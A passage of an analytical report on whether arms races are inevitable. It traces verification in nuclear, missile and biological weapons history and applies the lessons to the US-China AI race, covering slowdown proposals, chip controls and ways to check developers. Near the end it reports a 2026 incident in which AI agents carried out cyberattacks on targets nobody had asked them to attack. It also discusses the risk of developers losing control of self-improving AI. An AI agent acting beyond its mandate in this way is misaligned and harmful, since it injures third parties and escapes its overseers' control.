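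Careful design can sometimes make inspections safe enough for both sides. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on medium-range missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited visits. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

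### The main cases

Nobody could inspect German laboratories during the war, and Germany could have faked most of the evidence that reached the Allies. The stakes were also so high that even a fairly good check would not have justified stopping research in 1940 or 1941, as the example with a benefit of 1,000 shows.

Certainty about Germany's plans might have made a large difference in June 1942, when the Americans were about to pay for factories. If a completely trusted source had told Roosevelt that Germany had just decided against an industrial effort, the news would have removed the fear of a German bomb, which Walker thinks was essential to spending on that scale. Research would probably have continued, but more slowly. No such source existed, and the Alsos mission's evidence came only when the factories were almost ready.

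Soviet leaders could check on the American and British project because their spies reported on it accurately. The programme was real, so the information led to more weapons.

American inspectors in the Soviet Union would also have found a real atomic programme. They could have given Washington a better forecast of the first Soviet test than 1953. The debate over the hydrogen bomb might have been calmer without the shock of the 1949 test. But neither government was ready for inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report warning that the more thorough the inspections were, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". A Soviet proposal at the United Nations in 1959 raised the same concern.

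For the hydrogen bomb, the effect of verification would have depended on what was being checked. A report on Soviet research in January 1950 would have confirmed that the Soviets were working on the bomb and strengthened the case for Truman's decision to pursue it. A ban on testing could have been checked from outside the Soviet Union, because American instruments could detect a large explosion there. Either side could still have continued its research in secret, but it would have had only an untested design.

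Verification was therefore not the main obstacle to a test ban in 1952, but the American government did not propose one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial test ban in 1963, when both had had hydrogen bombs for years. Baliga and Sjöström think both governments may have been sincere.

The bomber and missile gaps are the clearest examples of verification working. The U-2 and the Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union without its permission, and most American analysts soon accepted what the photographs showed. If the satellites had arrived in 1958 instead of 1960, they would have removed much of the reason for hurry, but they would have done less to reduce the final size of the American force, which did not depend only on fear of a Soviet lead.

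Khrushchev could hardly have offered inspections instead. Inspections would have reassured Americans who feared a surprise attack by showing that he had only four missiles, but they would also have revealed where the missiles were, which is what an American attacker would most have wanted to know.

Soviet fears about American biological weapons were easier to check, because the United States could open its former weapons laboratories. Visits in 1991 convinced Alibek that the American programme had ended, but his superiors still supported the Soviet one. Even if more thorough visits had taken place in 1972, they probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme from expanding, because the expansion owed more to ambitious scientists than to fear.

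The Soviet programme was much harder for Americans to check. Cross and Carus write that intelligence agencies look for visible signs such as special military units, training exercises and distinctive weapons, and can seldom detect small secret programmes. Biopreparat was enormous, but its research looked civilian. If American officials had discovered it in 1975, they would still have had little need for biological weapons of their own, but they could have pressed Moscow fifteen years earlier and improved their defences.

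### Argentina and Brazil

Mutual inspections between Argentina and Brazil are often credited with ending a nuclear rivalry. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries developed nuclear technology outside international supervision, and both secretly learned to enrich uranium, which can fuel either a power station or a bomb. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect each other's nuclear plants. ABACC's timeline dates the first inspections to 1991–92. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has said that ABACC "helped end a potential disastrous nuclear arms race".

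The order of events suggests that verification played a smaller role. In 1977 Paul Findley, an American congressman, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. According to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, Argentine officials liked the idea but Brazilian officials dismissed it. Brazil's president had already written in 1974 that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled other disputes, including one over a dam at Itaipu.

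Argentina and Brazil settled their dam dispute in 1979. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and Argentina and Brazil then returned to civilian rule. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited the enrichment plants that each country had built in secret. Regular inspections began only after all this.

Findley's proposal was much like the arrangement of 1991, and the technology was broadly the same, so better political relations probably explain most of the change. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that, in arms control generally, the design of verification matters only once both sides are open to an agreement. Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes the two presidents of the mid-1980s as taking "a leap of faith".

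The feared race may also have been less advanced than it looked. Spektor (2015) writes in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that some Brazilian officers wanted nuclear weapons eventually but never had much political support. The navy, which came to dominate the programme, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against building a bomb. Argentina still had some reason to worry, because Brazil had prepared a site for nuclear tests, which President Fernando Collor symbolically closed in 1990.

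Inspections helped the new relationship between Argentina and Brazil to last. The first plan was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but the negotiators realised that any discrepancy could start a quarrel between the two governments. They therefore gave the job to an independent agency, ABACC, which one Brazilian expert compared to cotton between two crystals. ABACC also gave other countries evidence that both programmes were peaceful, though the IAEA took about three years to accept that it could do the work.

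### The inspections of Russian biological sites

The United States, Britain and Russia tried to check each other's biological sites in the same period. Visits in 1991 left all sides dissatisfied, and in September 1992 Russia agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site, subject to protection of commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments agreed on procedures, but the governments never reached an agreement.

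British and American teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three, they found signs of work that the Biological Weapons Convention banned, including large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing clouds of germs, and room for equipment to fill weapons. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, but the Russians would let the teams see these only if the teams gave up visits elsewhere.

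Russia insisted on visits in return. In early 1994 its experts went to three American sites, two of which belonged to the drug company Pfizer, and to a British company that had packaged anthrax vaccine for troops in the 1991 Gulf War. Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The three governments held their last meeting in 1995, and the American secretary of state never answered a letter the Russian foreign minister sent the following April.

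The visits were better at finding evidence of past violations than at showing that the violations had stopped. The teams knew what to look for because two defectors, Pasechnik and Alibek, had described the sites. But visits to civilian plants could not show what was happening in military laboratories that Russia kept closed. A government that fears a rival's programme needs evidence that the programme does not exist, which is much harder to get from a few visits.

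Pfizer's experience also turned the American drug industry against inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few countries had expected the United States to reject both the draft and the format of the negotiations. According to an openDemocracy article, one American objection was that inspectors could find equipment suited to making weapons, and secret military research, and still not know whether the host was cheating. A biotechnology plant may need the same equipment for medicines as for weapons, and the treaty allows secret military research on defences.

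### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a general explanation for why states can inspect some technologies and not others. Almost all military technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies into four groups, based on how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

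| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Close inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone", where the necessary inspections reveal too much, as with biotechnology since 1953 |

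Nuclear inspectors need close access because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But they learn little about a country's other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal commercial nuclear secrets for the Soviet Union. Still, they thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

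Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and placed five of them in the dead zone for at least part of their history: biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and space technology. They found only one agreement covering any of these, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

The theory is consistent with the contrast between ABACC and the visits to Russia, but political motives could also explain it. Argentina and Brazil wanted to show that their programmes were peaceful, while Russia was protecting military laboratories that had worked on illegal weapons. Russia would have had that reason to refuse access even if nobody else had used biotechnology.

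Chemical weapons also make the boundary of the dead zone look uncertain. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised weapons whose underlying science is common in civilian industry, yet they place only modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does include inspections, with limits that chemical companies wanted in order to protect their trade secrets. Some inspection of biological sites may therefore have been more practical than the theory implies.

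A technology can become easier to check over time, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspections of both missile bases and space-launch sites because both used similar rockets and launch pads. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. By the early 1970s the two countries could agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise once both countries put them in underground silos.

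The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse, which both explanations leave out: a freeze could have fixed the American lead in place. In 1964 the Soviet Union had only about 200 ICBM launchers, and the United States was building many more. By the time the two countries agreed on limits in 1972, each had more than 1,000 launchers. Satellites could count them, but verification had come too late to prevent the buildup.

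## The claim applied to artificial intelligence

American officials now make the racing argument about China and artificial intelligence. In 2025 the White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several similar statements. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI does not reliably pursue the goals people give it. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, said that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere.

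Vance's warning depends on the inevitability premise because he assumed that China would continue during an American pause. Hegseth and Schumer said only that delay is dangerous, which could be true even if China slowed down too.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shares Vance's assumption but concludes that companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

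Others deny that anything forces the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks that new technologies develop where the money is and that regulation can change where that is. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race may create one, because each government takes the other's spending as a sign of aggression. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) repeat their earlier argument that both countries would prefer mutual restraint.

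People in this debate use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Katzke and Futerman define it as AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An official who says that China is racing for super intelligence may therefore mean only that Chinese companies are making better chatbots.

### Whether China is racing

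Capable Chinese developers certainly exist. Two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have published models that anyone can download and run.

It is much less clear that the Chinese state is racing towards superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's sense. President Xi Jinping's public statements suggest caution. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that he said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he proposed shared rules and technical standards in July, and in November called on China and the United States to work together against AI security risks. But such statements are easy to make, and they suit a country that is behind. They may also not match what a state does, as when the Soviet Union signed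 a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its own biological weapons programme.

China's purchases of chips are better evidence, though still ambiguous. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chips that the American company Nvidia may sell it under licence. He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry and were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would presumably buy every chip it could, whereas one preparing for a long rivalry might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on an American supplier. The small orders are therefore some evidence that China is not trying to win quickly, but they are not evidence against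 a long-term ambition to lead.

Chinese officials have more direct evidence of American intentions. They can read the Action Plan, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation. The commission cannot start such a programme, but people abroad may mistake its recommendation for government policy. When Amodei published his September essay, China's commerce ministry treated it as proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Soviet analysts had made a similar mistake when they took a speculative article in an American military journal for government policy. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher, offered the explanation that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes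 "strategic infrastructure".

### How far China depends on American work

Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American ones. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based. Meta released its Llama models for others to use, and DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on them. Developers can also train one model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had done this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three, so it has a commercial reason to stress how much they copy.

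Learning that a method works can help a rival. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Soviet physicists had likewise learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when American progress is faster, China gets comparable systems sooner, and that the reverse is also true.

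The example also suggests that DeepSeek was largely independent of OpenAI. A company that could match o1 in four months must already have had most of the necessary skills, so OpenAI probably sped up DeepSeek's work but did not cause it. American companies learn from Chinese ones too. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

China depends more heavily on foreign chips. A company can copy an idea from a paper, but making advanced chips requires factories, huge investment and skills learned through practice. Arbel and Tokson note that leads in making the machines that print the finest circuits have lasted for decades. The American government can therefore slow Chinese developers without their consent, and in November it tightened its controls again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. But the controls also give China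 a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make them less effective.

On this evidence, the Chinese effort is real and would probably continue whatever American companies did, since Chinese companies have their own customers. Its pace is at least partly a response to the United States, because American discoveries speed it up and American talk of a race gives Chinese officials a reason to support it.

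### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

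The signatories accepted that rivals would probably continue if one company stopped, but thought the companies might all slow down together. The claim that rivals will build the technology anyway leaves out this possibility. Agreement should be easier between American companies than between countries, because Congress can pass a law that binds all the companies.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also urged the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam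 Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

How much American developers would lose by waiting depends on how independent Chinese progress is of their own. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and American developers wait an extra three months before each new generation of models.

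| How much of the American delay also delays China | American lead after one generation | When the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | After two generations |
| Half | 4.5 months | After four generations |
| All | 6 months | Never |

The six-month figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much an American delay would also delay China. But a single wait would leave the United States ahead in every row of the table. The risk comes from many such waits while China does not slow down at all.

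Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to benefit itself, for supporting AI regulation. Karpf, who wants more regulation, also distrusted Amodei's role, because Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could gain from rules that hold back its competitors. This is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

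### How the two governments have responded

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

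Trump's argument differs from those of the 1950s, when Americans wanted more missiles because they thought they were behind. If the United States is leading "by a lot", as he says, a short delay is less risky than it would be for a country that was behind. He could reply that the United States leads only because it has never slowed down.

Trump's administration does accept some voluntary limits. On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but they did not promise to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

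Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, objected that Amodei's plan was unfair. He said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject the missile freeze the United States proposed in 1964. A country that refuses to stop while it is behind might still agree to stop once it has caught up, or in return for something it wants, such as chips. Xiang's objection therefore does not show that China would race regardless of what the United States did.

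The two governments have reached narrower agreements. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. None of these agreements commits either side to slow down if the other does, so the probability that China would race even if the United States held back (*q* at the start of this report) is still a guess.

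### How developers could be checked

Katzke and Futerman suggest combining several kinds of verification. Intelligence agencies could watch energy use and construction, outside auditors could examine how developers use their computers, and devices built into chips could help enforce an agreement. Amodei's evaluators would add checks from inside the developers, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

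| What to check | What it could reveal | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country has, and possibly how developers use it | Smuggling, chips rented abroad and chips that China makes itself |
| Data centres | Large new sites and heavy use of electricity | The same computers can serve customers or train a new model |
| Work inside companies | Plans, experiments, failed safety tests and incidents | Evaluators could learn commercial and military secrets |
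| Companies' own reports | Risks and incidents that outsiders could not see | A dishonest company can leave things out |

Many proposals for checking AI rely on the amount of computing power a model needs, but that amount becomes a less reliable guide as methods improve. Arbel and Tokson write that much of the American lead came from computing power, data and money until OpenAI's o1 model shifted competition towards better algorithms. They add that Chinese companies are under pressure to get more out of the computing power they have.

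Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations, or single calculation steps, to train. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips can finish the job in about 116 days. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, then after three years 1,250 chips can train an equally good model in the same time. Inspectors who look only for very large training runs would miss this smaller one, and any limit on the computing used for training would have to fall every year to stay useful.

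But developers also need chips for experiments before they train a final model, and AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Inspectors might therefore learn more from a developer's total supply of chips than from the size of any one training run.

A superintelligence project now looks harder to distinguish from ordinary AI work than Katzke and Futerman expected in April 2025. They wrote that it would be easy to distinguish because it would need huge, dedicated facilities. But companies are building huge data centres for ordinary customers, and Amodei writes that AI is already helping them to build its successors. If superintelligence comes out of this commercial work, there may be no separate project for a satellite to find. AI would then fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", along with biotechnology.

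Close inspection would also face the problem Trump described, since a country in the lead does not want to show its rival how it got there. Chinese evaluators at Anthropic would create this problem, although American evaluators there do not. The two countries might start with checks that reveal less, such as counting chips, though these would also provide weaker evidence.

Katzke and Futerman reply that verification need not be perfect. If both sides think a race would be disastrous, each needs only reasonable confidence that the other is holding back. The earlier finding that higher stakes call for more reliable checks applies to a government that mainly fears coming second. A government that mainly fears losing control of its own AI can stop on weaker evidence, because racing would be dangerous even if its rival were cheating.

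### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Governments ordered and paid for the atomic bomb, which had little use to anyone else. AI companies build their models to sell, so they would keep developing them even if the United States and China were on good terms. This commercial motive makes a rival effort more likely to exist. It also means that American companies would keep racing each other even if China were proven not to be racing.

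Millions of people already use AI at work and at home, whereas a missile is useful only as a threat. People would therefore lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up a weapon, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases. But his plan would avoid most of this loss, because it would leave existing models in use and only delay more powerful ones.

A lead is less valuable when rivals can copy it quickly. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, while OpenAI had the only well-known reasoning model for four months. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the AI race has no finish line and that getting ahead brings only small, temporary rewards. Supporters of racing can answer that this would change if AI took over AI research, because a developer a few months ahead might then improve its systems so quickly that nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt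 this because returns to research usually diminish, and hardware and electricity would still limit progress. The history of weapons can't settle the question because people, not the weapons themselves, designed each new generation.

AI could also harm the country that builds it, even if no enemy acts. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but the incident alarmed Amodei, who fears that a more capable group could do enormous harm within 6 to 12 months. Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, but they do not choose their own targets as these agents did. If a hurried developer loses control of its AI, building it first does not prevent the disaster that the race was supposed to prevent.

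Supporters and critics of racing draw opposite conclusions from these differences. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, quick copying and weak verification are reasons to keep racing and to restrict chips, since the United States cannot count on stopping China or catching it cheating. Amodei accepts the chip restrictions but would give up part of the lead to make time for safety work.

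Arbel and Tokson agree that a lead is worth having, but they would weigh it against other benefits and drawbacks, as governments do when they regulate medicines or cars. They also want international agreements on military AI. Katzke and Futerman would go further and have the United States and China negotiate a ban on building superintelligence, at home as well as abroad. They and other critics can argue that if China can copy American advances within months, racing gains very little time and brings the most dangerous systems closer for everyone.
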